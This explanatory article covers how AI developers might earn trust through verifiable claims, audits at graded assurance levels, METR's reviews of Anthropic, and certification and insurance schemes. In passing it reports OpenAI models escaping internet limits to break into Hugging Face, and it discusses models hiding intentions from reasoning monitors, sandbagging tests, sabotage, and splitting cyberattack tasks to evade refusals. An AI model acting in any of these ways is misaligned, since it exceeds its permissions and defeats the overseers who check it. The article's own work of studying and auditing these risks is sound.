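# Can AI developers earn trust through conduct that others can check?

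## What it means for an AI developer to earn trust

AI developers are the companies and other organisations that build AI models. The best known, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and regularly make public statements about how safely they do it. Customers, governments, rival developers and the public must decide how far to rely on those statements. In 2020 a large group of researchers, some of whom worked for developers, proposed that developers should earn trust by acting in ways that others can check. People who study AI governance still disagree about whether this can work.

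### What an outsider would need to see

Take an ordinary announcement. A company releases a model and states that it tested the model for dangerous abilities, say the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and that it acted on the results. An outsider who wanted to know whether this is true would have to see at least:

- which version of the model the company tested, and whether customers now use that same version
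- the test tasks, and the score that the company had fixed in advance as too dangerous
- how hard the testers tried to draw the ability out, since a half-hearted attempt finds little
- all the results, including any that the company left out of its report
- who ran the tests, who paid them, and whether they were free to publish bad news
- a record of the decision that followed, showing what the company changed and why
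- evidence that the new safeguards work and are still running

Almost all of this is internal to the company. Developers usually publish a system card with each model, which reports the model's tests, limits and safeguards. But the developer writes the card and chooses what to include, so readers get more detail but still have to take the company's word for it.

The announcement's claim that the company acted on the test results is also harder to check than its claim that it ran the tests. A complete log could settle whether the company ran them. But whether it acted on the results depends on its reasons, so an outsider would need some reason to think that the company would have behaved differently had the results been different.

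In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage and colleagues (2020) use the term "verifiable claim" for a statement that is precise enough to turn out false and that people can support or challenge with evidence and argument. Evidence that makes the claim more or less likely is enough; mathematical proof is not required. Their examples vary in precision. One is a developer's promise to follow its own data usage rules, and an inspector with access to the right records could catch a developer breaking it. Another is a promise to act in line with society's interests, which is so vague that a developer could defend almost any conduct under it.

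The same report acknowledges that narrow properties are easier to verify than the general ones people care about. For example, outsiders can check a model's score on a particular biology test, but the public wants to know whether the model is safe. Engineers in the nuclear and aviation industries address this problem with an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. In the biology example, the broad claim might be that the model gives a novice no substantial help towards a weapon. The smaller claims would be that the tests cover the difficult steps, that the testers drew out the model's full abilities, and that the safeguards block whatever help the tests found. Anything the developer asserts without support counts as an assumption. Laying out the argument this way shows outsiders which facts are missing, even though it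 gives them no new ones.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an outsider's willingness to rely on a developer's word or conduct. A developer is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance, whether or not anyone believes it does. Trust and trustworthiness do not always go together. Good publicity can win a careless developer trust it has not earned, and people then use its models for things they should not. People can also be suspicious of a careful developer because it cannot demonstrate its care, and they then go without something useful.

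For this reason more trust is a poor goal. An advertising campaign that doubled everyone's confidence in every developer would do harm wherever the confidence was undeserved, and a scandal that costs a corner-cutting firm its reputation is, from this angle, an improvement. Brundage and colleagues want trust to be well calibrated, meaning that confidence in a claim or a company should be proportional to the available evidence. They compare air travel. Passengers do not board an aircraft because the manufacturer ran a campaign about how much it values safety; they rely on a mass of technology, norms, laws and institutions that stand behind the aircraft. (The comparison comes with a footnote on recent crashes, as a reminder that even this apparatus can fail.)

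The report calls a developer "trustworthy" only if it routinely provides sufficient evidence for its claims. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which would include a scrupulous but secretive company even though outsiders have no way to tell that it is trustworthy.

Trusting an AI developer is different from trusting its models. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) borrows a distinction from the study of technology between trust in artifacts and trust in people, including institutions. Trust in an artifact depends mainly on whether it does its job and keeps doing it, while trust in people and institutions also depends on their motives and integrity. A hospital that asks whether a model reads scans accurately is asking about an artifact, but a government that asks whether a company would hold back a profitable release after a bad test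 result is asking about an institution, and can't find the answer in benchmark scores. Developers also replace their models often, so anyone who relies on a developer for long is relying on how it will handle models that don't exist yet. The paper leaves motives mostly outside the scope of its proposals, and critics can reasonably object to that.

### Why buyers cannot simply choose the careful developer

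Information asymmetry, in which one side of a deal knows facts that the other cannot see, makes it hard for customers to choose careful AI developers over careless ones. The economist George Akerlof worked out its consequences in 1970 using the example of used cars, where the seller knows whether the car is bad and the buyer does not. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) apply Akerlof's argument to AI. They argue that because good and bad systems are marketed in the same language, buyers discount everyone's claims equally, and a firm that pays for safety teams and outside testing cannot charge extra for them.

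For example, suppose a careful developer's product is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to make, while a careless developer's product is worth 40 and costs 20. Half the products on the market are of each kind. If buyers could tell them apart, they would pay between 80 and 100 for the careful product, and both sides would gain. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, 70. At that price the careful developer loses 10 on every sale and leaves the market, while the careless one makes 50. Once buyers notice that only careless products remain, they will pay at most 40, and the market settles there. Buyers and careful developers lose the gain of 20 they would have shared on each careful product, even though every buyer would have preferred a careful product at a fair price.

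The result depends on the share of careful developers. If they made up more than two thirds of the market, the average product would be worth more than 80, and careful developers could afford to stay in the market, in effect subsidising the rest.

Proof would change the outcome, within limits. A careful developer that could prove its care could charge up to 100, so it would be worth spending up to 20 per product on the proof. But a careless developer with the same proof could raise its price from 40 to 100, a gain of 60. The incentive to fake the proof is then three times as large as the incentive to produce it honestly, and proof that is easy to fake soon becomes worthless.

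The model covers only what a product is worth to its buyer, but much of the damage from a dangerous AI system would fall on people who never bought it. Even a perfectly informed buyer might therefore choose a carelessly made product if it were cheaper or better at the job. Customers cannot reward safety unless the information problem is solved, but solving it may well not be enough.

### From ethics principles to checkable conduct

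The AI industry first responded to public worry by publishing principles. Avin and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found over 80 organisations with published AI ethics principles, and more followed. These documents tend to cover the same themes, such as safety, privacy, fairness and the prevention of misuse, but contain much less about how to achieve them, which the article describes as a gap between the "what" and the "how". Brundage and colleagues had similarly complained the year before that principles are not binding, that it is often unclear what action they call for, and that outsiders can seldom tell whether a developer follows its own, which has led to accusations of "ethics washing". They still saw some value in published principles, which give people a standard for judging behaviour, and they saw verifiable claims as the next step.

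Their report grew out of an April 2019 workshop in San Francisco of 35 people from universities, industry laboratories and civil society groups. Its original subject was trust in AI development as a whole. Over successive drafts, partly because outside reviewers objected, the writers narrowed it to the verifiability of claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy. The final version had 59 authors and made ten recommendations, ranging from outside audits to precise measurement of computing power.

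In December 2021, twelve authors, two of them at OpenAI, published a shorter and updated version in *Science*. Its stated aim is an ecosystem in which developers "can earn trust - if they are trustworthy". Much of the argument depends on that condition, since an arrangement that raised confidence in every developer that joined would be no better than the advertising campaign. Avin and colleagues want information to flow from developers, through outside experts, to people who can use it: customers choosing a product, employees choosing an employer, investors, courts and regulators. They also want developers to face consequences for failures, because evidence of good conduct means more where bad conduct is penalized.

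The intended audience also includes rival developers. A company that cannot tell whether its competitors are cutting corners has a reason to cut corners itself, and Brundage and colleagues hoped that checkable claims would weaken this pressure. But they acknowledged that people may not bother to check claims even when they can, just as consumers who say they value privacy often choose convenience. And even if someone finds that a claim is false, the people the developer has harmed may lack the power to do anything about it. They therefore called for regulation alongside their own recommendations.

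### How far the public trusts AI companies

Americans have little confidence in AI companies. In a Pew survey published in 2025, cited by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 59% of the US public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. So did 55% of the AI experts surveyed, which makes the result hard to attribute to ignorance of the technology. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the same public figure, 59%, from a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Only 8% had "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of confidence, the top two answers (Pew Research Center, 2026). Although the total did not change, opinion divided by party. Republicans and Democrats were almost level in 2024, but by 2026 the share with little or no confidence had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats.

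Quinnipiac University Poll's more recent *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 74% of Americans had not so much trust or none at all in the leaders of AI companies. The difference between 59% and 74% does not establish that trust collapsed within seven months, because the earlier question concerned companies and the later one their leaders. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, warns that small changes in wording can shift answers substantially, though the five surveys it compares all lean negative on AI in general.

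Trends are clearer when one pollster repeats the same question. Gallup found that the share of Americans who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 (*Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly*, 2025), then slipped to 27% (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). But the question covers any business that uses AI, not just the few that build it.

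In a May 2026 survey by the polling company Morning Consult, only 12% of US adults agreed that the leaders of AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy, and 13% agreed that the companies are upfront about risks (Laughlin 2026, *The AI Trust Report*). Even the most popular favourable statement won just 31%, so these figures are less damning than they look. Many respondents had no opinion of particular developers, including 44% for OpenAI and 73% for Anthropic. A public that is wary of the whole industry and has little basis for telling one firm from another fits the lemons story fairly well. Trust also varies by country. Net trust in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot (the share who trust it minus the share who do not), was 18 points in the United States and 3 in Canada, but 72 in India and 80 in Nigeria.

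Americans are using chatbots more despite low trust in AI developers. Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of US adults used chatbots in early 2026, up from a third in 2024. So far, then, low trust alone has put limited commercial pressure on developers. These polls can't show whether the distrust is deserved, because respondents have no special access to the companies' records. But they do show that people want outside checks. In the Quinnipiac University Poll survey, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development.

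People who accept that outsiders know too little about developers draw four conclusions. Some think that outside checking, done well, can earn developers the trust they deserve. Others think that buyers, insurers and investors could make good conduct profitable if they had reliable signs of it. The other two groups are sceptical of trust that developers earn voluntarily. One thinks that only binding law will keep developers to good conduct once it becomes expensive, and the other thinks that evidence about conduct reveals too little about a company's motives to justify relying on it. Much of the disagreement is about questions that evidence can help to answer: whether honesty is profitable, what checking costs and how much it can cover, whether the checkers are reliable, whether audit reports, ratings and other signs of trustworthiness stay truthful once money depends on them, and whether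 a developer that breaks a promise faces any consequences.

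## The case that outside checking can earn developers trust

AI developers hold most of the evidence about their own conduct, but it is hard for them to share it in a form outsiders can believe without giving away secrets that would help a thief or a rival. Supporters of outside checking think other industries have largely solved this problem and that AI developers could do the same. Companies let financial auditors examine their accounts, pay specialists to attack their networks and send products to testing laboratories. The public relies on the checkers' reports without seeing the confidential material behind them.

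### Seven mechanisms

Avin and colleagues proposed seven mechanisms for moving evidence from developers to the public. Four of them work inside the developer:

- Red-team exercises, in which specialists attack the developer's own system as an adversary would, so that the developer can fix what they find. If it publishes the results, outsiders learn which attacks it prepared for.
- Audit trails, meaning records of training data, risk assessments and tests. An inspector can use them later to reconstruct what the company knew and when.
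- Interpretability research, which tries to explain why a model produced a particular output. Outsiders can use a good explanation to investigate an accident or a bias, though a developer could also use these techniques to mislead them.
- Privacy-preserving machine learning, which limits how far training exposes personal data. In federated learning, for example, raw data never leave the user's device. Outsiders can then check a privacy promise against the system's design instead of trusting employees not to look.

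Three more bring in outsiders:

- Third-party auditing, in which an independent body sees restricted information and reports whether the developer's claims are true.
- Bias and safety bounties, which are payments to anyone who finds a flaw in a released system. Twitter offered them in July 2021 for biases in its image-cropping algorithm. Outsiders learn about flaws that the developer missed.
- Incident sharing, in which developers report failures to a common pool such as the AI Incident Database. Outsiders learn how systems go wrong in use, although a developer has reasons to keep its own failures quiet.

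The mechanisms depend on one another. If a company keeps no audit trails, an auditor has to rely on what employees remember, and the public has only the company's word for an internal red team's findings until somebody else checks them. Avin and colleagues add that audits build trust only if people trust the auditors.

### What an audit of a frontier developer is

The most detailed work since then has been on auditing, above all *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which has 48 authors. Miles Brundage, who also led the 2020 report, founded AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier developers. Five of the paper's authors work there.

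In their definition, a frontier AI audit has two parts. The auditor verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, such as the law, good industry practice and the company's own policies. Both parts require an independent auditor with deep access to non-public information. A company can do well on one part and badly on the other. If it truthfully reports that it ran two weak tests, the auditor can verify the claim but would still find that the testing falls short of any reasonable standard.

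The proposed audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. It would exclude broader effects on society, such as the gradual loss of human skills, because they are hard to link to what one company did.

Brundage and colleagues want developers to publish more, but they give several reasons why publication will never be enough. Some facts are dangerous to publish. For example, a full account of how a company's safeguards against biological weapons work would help people get round them. Other facts are commercially valuable. The information that companies do publish is selective and often needs an expert to interpret it. Outsiders can test the public products themselves, but a developer may keep its riskiest systems for internal use or selected customers.

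One difficulty with this argument is that the developer decides what counts as confidential, and almost anything a critic wants to see could plausibly help a competitor. Auditing reduces the problem because the auditor sees the withheld material and can tell the public whether the developer had a good reason to withhold it.

Outsiders may also notice things that insiders miss. Close-knit teams can dismiss their own doubts, and a safety team facing a launch date may feel pressure to narrow its tests or sign off early. An auditor who works with several developers can compare their methods and pass on what works. There is already some evidence that outside testing helps. Government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems that developers fixed before releasing their models.

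Brundage and colleagues prefer that private auditors, commercial or nonprofit, do most of the auditing. They doubt that public agencies can hire enough specialists or keep pace with the industry, and they are wary of giving one institution too much power over AI. Governments would accredit and supervise the private auditors and punish them for negligence.

### Why auditors should look at the whole company

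An audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company if they take a finding about one part as a finding about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four kinds.

Portfolio blindness comes from auditing only a developer's most visible system. Developers have many others, including early versions, research models and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models, during internal testing, got around the limits on their internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The day before, an auditor who had examined only OpenAI's public chatbot could have given it an accurate and favourable report.

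Configuration drift makes a correct audit finding go out of date. Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot in March and finds it safe. In April the company lets it run code and loosens a filter. The underlying model has not changed, but the product can now do things that nobody audited. So Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to include the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change.

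A system built from safe parts can also be unsafe. A model may refuse to plan a cyberattack when a user asks outright, yet help with each step when a program splits the job into harmless-looking tasks across separate chats. Conversely, a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls. Testing a model in isolation can therefore make a company look better or worse than it is.

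The last error is to judge a company's security by its public service alone. A company may protect that service with logins, usage limits and monitoring, but store its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on poorly guarded machines. A thief who copies the weights can run the model with no safeguards. An auditor who tested only the public service would praise the company's security and miss its weakest point. At least two frontier developers have already lost research-related intellectual property to theft.

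To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to examine a company's AI systems together with its computing hardware and its governance, meaning who makes decisions, on what evidence and under what pressures. Large training runs use a lot of hardware, so a complete account of its use could reveal a model that the company had not mentioned.

### Four levels of assurance

Few audits could examine all of this, and readers need to know how much a particular audit covered. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is favourable. An auditor could in principle reach AAL-3 and report with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible.

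The levels differ partly in how much access the auditor has to a model. With "black-box" access, the auditor sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs. "White-box" access extends to the weights and internal workings, and "gray-box" access falls in between.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What the auditor may conclude | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
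| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; some internal documents and company statements | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities; limited red-teaming; a few interviews | There are no glaring problems in the system examined | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; sample logs; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; staff in several departments | Rerunning some of the company's tests; comparing written policy with practice | The company did what it said in the areas examined | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
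| AAL-3, high | Ongoing, over several years | White-box access to all models; relevant internal messages; authority to examine anything | Automated monitoring; reviewing major decisions as they happen | There is no major hidden training run or serious misstatement | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus training data and short-notice visits to facilities | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; surprise inspections; several independent teams | The company complied, even if it had been trying to cheat | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

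Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but they are much less likely to catch deliberate deception. AAL-4 draws on the verification of arms control treaties, where inspectors must assume the other side has the means and motive to cheat. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. When they wrote, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

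Suppose a developer says, "We ran our dangerous-capability tests before release and followed our policy." In a three-week audit at AAL-1, the auditor would read the policy and a summary of the tests, speak to a few key employees and run its own tests on the model. It would notice if the policy required a biology test that the summary left out, or if the model did far better at dangerous tasks than the developer had reported. But it would largely take the developer's word for when the tests happened and whether the documents describe what staff did.

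An AAL-2 auditor would rerun some of the developer's tests, confirm that customers are using the same version of the model, and compare the release checklist with the accounts of the people who filled it in. If the developer had run ten tests and reported only the six best results, the auditor would have a good chance of finding out. Brundage and colleagues' example conclusion for this level is almost identical to the developer's claim, so AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor could properly confirm it. The auditor would still have to assume that the sampled records were typical, that nobody had forged them, and that it knew about all the developer's models.

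At AAL-3 the auditor would already be working with the company when it considered the release. The auditor could watch the tests and the decision as they happened, question anyone involved, and use records of computing power to look for undisclosed training runs. It would have to trust that its monitoring equipment worked and that at least one of the auditors was honest and competent. At AAL-4 the auditor would test those assumptions too, using tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. Even then, a flaw in the cryptography, a compromised chip supply or a completely new trick could defeat the audit.

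All of this shows what the developer did, but not whether it would have acted differently if the tests had gone badly. Long engagements help here because an auditor who watches many releases will probably see some bad results and what the developer does about them.

### The first audits

Brundage and colleagues count a 2025 review of Anthropic among the first AAL-1 audits. The reviewer was METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and employs three of the paper's authors. Anthropic had written a report arguing that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It then asked METR to criticise the report in public.

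METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in unusual detail how METR checked the report. From August 20, METR staff read the unredacted report, a critical review by one of Anthropic's teams, and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. They also gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny, including that no one had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests.

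METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down, and people who monitor its reasoning will miss them. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic seems to have been mistaken about its own model rather than hiding anything, and it found the mistake because METR asked a more precise question than any reader of the published report could have.

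METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was very low. It disagreed most sharply about whether a model could behave badly out of something like instinct, without any reasoning that would reveal this to monitors. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had addressed many of the criticisms. METR also examined the passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and judged that Anthropic had reasonable grounds for removing them.

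METR took a good deal on trust. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models. To check the company's answers, it asked to interview employees who had not seen them, but it had managed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. Anthropic also had the right to review the text before publication, although it changed nothing. These limits fit AAL-1, where an auditor can catch an honest mistake but would have little defence against a company that set out to deceive it.

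Two other exercises in 2025 were narrower. OpenAI and Anthropic assessed the safety of each other's systems. Both had skilled testers, but the companies are direct competitors, so neither was the disinterested third party that the definition of an audit requires. OpenAI also brought in outside reviewers before it released gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download. One reviewer, METR, recommended changes to the experiments OpenAI was using to measure the models' dangerous abilities, and in October 2025 it published a summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up. Reviewing test methods is especially useful for such models because a developer cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

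### Deeper access in 2026

Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports continued in 2026. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. In May it was much more critical of another report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the same model automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) objected to the small sample and the wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but on other grounds, including its own tests of the model. It expected Anthropic to correct the public version, and kept its first review available beside an updated one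 so that readers could see its original objections.

This is good evidence that an auditor can criticise a developer in public and keep working with it. But all of these reviews started from a document that the developer wrote, and a developer can leave a subject out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had less of this weakness. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, so it could assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. This access partly addresses portfolio blindness.

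Auditors have also begun to work inside developers' offices. In what Charnock and colleagues call an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get roughly the access to systems, staff and documents that an employee doing similar work would have. In the first one, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes.

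Auditors may need contact with staff more than they need a large volume of documents. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He argues that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he says.

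In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to hosting embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR staff had started to receive employee-like access. Lighter reviews continued at the same time. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire and one interview, and Anthropic could edit the summary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the company's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto publication of that review, though it made no redactions. Readers told only that "METR reviewed Anthropic" could not distinguish these reviews from the much deeper work at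 the company that autumn, which is a practical argument for labelling audits by level.

The deepest assessment so far came out on November 5, after METR had spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team examined internal performance data on released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already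 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Whether they had crossed it bears directly on whether Anthropic is following its own policy, and outsiders could hardly have judged that from public information.

However, the public could not see most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and state whether its findings depended on redacted material. So on many points readers now have METR's word about Anthropic instead of Anthropic's own, which is a real gain only if METR is competent and independent.

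Audits are also supposed to change what developers do, but there is little public evidence that they do. The Belfer Center's November 2026 study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, covers 449 outside evaluations of frontier AI published since March 2023. It identified 179 findings of significant risk, and for 154 of them (86%) it found no specific and proportionate response from the company in public documents. Companies may well have fixed some of these problems without announcing it or crediting the evaluator, so the true rate of response is probably higher. But outsiders can't see those fixes, so the fixes do nothing to earn trust. Most of these evaluations also involved much less access and contact than an embedded assessment. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and that developers state which recommendations they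 will adopt and report on their progress.

On the published evidence, no audit had clearly reached AAL-2 by December 2026. AAL-2 takes months, and the embedded assessments at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in the summer were too short. METR's 11-week assessment, which drew on interviews and internal records, came closest. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. It also studied the pace of research, whereas an AAL-2 audit would examine the company's safety practices more broadly and check how they actually work. In January, Brundage and colleagues had thought AAL-2 might be achievable by the middle of the year.

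## The case that buyers, insurers and investors can reward good conduct

An audit takes money and staff time, and it can cause delays. If customers never see the report, they pay the same price whatever the auditor found. Some people who favour outside checking therefore think it solves only part of the problem. They want buyers, insurers, investors and courts to treat developers with good results better than the rest, so that companies benefit from being careful.

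### Responsible processes and trustworthy outcomes

Papakonstantinou and colleagues, whose paper the Digital Trust Council published in July 2026, distinguish "responsible AI" from "trustworthy AI". Responsible AI refers to a company's internal practices, such as ethics reviews and model testing, while trustworthy AI refers to how its systems affect people once they are in use. A company can follow every recommended process and still sell a system that serves people badly. Car buyers, by comparison, rely on crash tests and accident reports, not just the dealer's word that the factory is well run.

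They trace the "trust gap" to three causes, each of which makes the others worse:

- Buyers cannot tell careful developers from imitators, so they don't pay extra for care (the lemons problem).
- Evaluators mostly test a model before its release. The results people care about depend on the whole system in use, including who uses it, for what purpose and under whose supervision.
- Most measures track harm avoided. Once a company has cleared the minimum, it has little reason to show that its product does any good.

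The paper compares ten existing instruments, including the European Union's rules for high-risk AI and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. None requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. Only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss scheme, scored strongly as a signal to the market.

The proposed remedy is a tiered certificate from an independent body. Companies could earn the lowest tier with evidence that many already have, such as test results and incident records. Higher tiers would require stronger evidence of good outcomes. For an AI tutor, the lowest tier might show that the company tests for harmful answers and follows up complaints, while the highest might show that pupils who used the tutor learned more than similar pupils who did not. One model is LEED, a four-level rating system for green buildings that lets builders offset weakness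 in one area with strength in another.

Outcomes are much less informative about rare disasters. Suppose a careless developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and a careful one has a 0.2% chance. After five years the careless developer still has about a 90% chance of a clean record, against 99% for the careful one. A certifier who looked only at outcomes could hardly tell them apart. For the most serious risks from frontier AI, certifiers would have to go back to inspecting internal processes. They would also need a minimum safety standard, and no amount of benefit could make up for failing it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues include a "risk floor" among the things a certificate should combine.

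### How each reward would work

Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that many buyers choose based on price, convenience, speed or brand, and may ignore a certificate. They therefore want people who control large sums of money to build certificates into their routine decisions.

Business buyers have already rewarded good security practices through SOC 2, a standard for auditing how securely a company handles its customers' data. No law required software suppliers to adopt it, but large companies began asking for an independent security report when they chose suppliers, and a supplier without one risked losing the sale. Suppliers then had a reason to ask the same of their own suppliers. Suppliers that meet the standard gain access to contracts, which may be worth far more than a slightly higher price. But a pass-or-fail report gives them no reason to do more than pass, which is an argument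 for tiered ratings.

Insurers could reward careful companies with lower premiums. Suppose a company that sells AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) has a 4% chance each year of facing a $50 million claim. Its expected loss is $2 million a year, and an insurer will charge somewhat more than that. Better safeguards might cut the chance to 1% and the expected loss to $500,000. If an audit convinces the insurer that the safeguards work, it can lower the premium by about $1.5 million a year, and the company saves money if the safeguards cost less than that. Without the audit, the insurer would have to charge careful and careless companies the same.

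The calculation is easy only because the example supplies the probabilities. Insurers usually estimate them from past claims, and AI agents have little claims history. AI failures may also come all at once. Car accidents are mostly independent, but a flaw in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of companies in the same week.

Governments are large customers too. An agency can make an audit a condition of bidding for a contract, and reserve the right to cancel if the developer's conduct gets worse. These terms bind only the companies that want the contract, so they don't require a law covering the whole industry. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) set purchasing conditions for a different purpose. It directed federal agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".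 Purchasing rules can reward whatever the current government wants, which may not be safety. They are also weak when an agency depends too heavily on one supplier to credibly threaten to leave.

Investors can ask for audit results before they buy a stake. They can offer less money to a company that has none, or make part of the money conditional on fixing a problem. Investors have a broader interest in a developer's conduct than most of its customers do, because a lawsuit or scandal years later can destroy the value of their shares. But investors need to understand the audit, or pay someone who does.

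### AIUC-1, a certificate with insurance attached

One scheme already combines several of these rewards. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up backed by venture capital, launched a certificate called AIUC-1 in 2025. It applies to AI agents and has more than 50 requirements in six areas, which Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes as follows:

- Data and privacy: controls on who can see customer data, and safeguards against leaks and unauthorised training.
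- Security: resistance to attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.
- Safety: outside testing for harmful outputs, and human review of the ones that monitors flag.
- Reliability: tests for invented facts and for actions the agent had no permission to take.
- Accountability: named people in charge, plans for failures and checks on suppliers.
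- Society: barriers to using the agent for cyberattacks or to threaten national security.

Sigman works for Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC approved. He says most organisations finish the process in four to eight weeks. The company first decides which of its agents to submit. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards and helps to close them. It then tests how the agent behaves under simulated attacks, which number in the thousands according to Zeno.FM's podcast episode *AIUC-1*. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and there is a full audit every year.

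In October 2026 the scheme partnered with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body that governs SOC 2 (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Their joint offering pairs a SOC 2 examination of a company's general controls with AIUC-1 testing of its agents. Companies that already ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report could fairly easily start asking for both. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the pairing a promising step, though her firm sells this kind of work. She adds that buyers still need to know who did an assessment, which safeguards it covered and what it left out.

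Most companies that pay for the certificate sell or use agents. Sigman names companies in healthcare, finance, defence and insurance as good candidates, along with any company whose customers are asking how it governs AI. BlackLine, which makes software for corporate finance departments, announced in November that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Since June, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit, has let certified companies add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries in its public registry, to help business customers find them.

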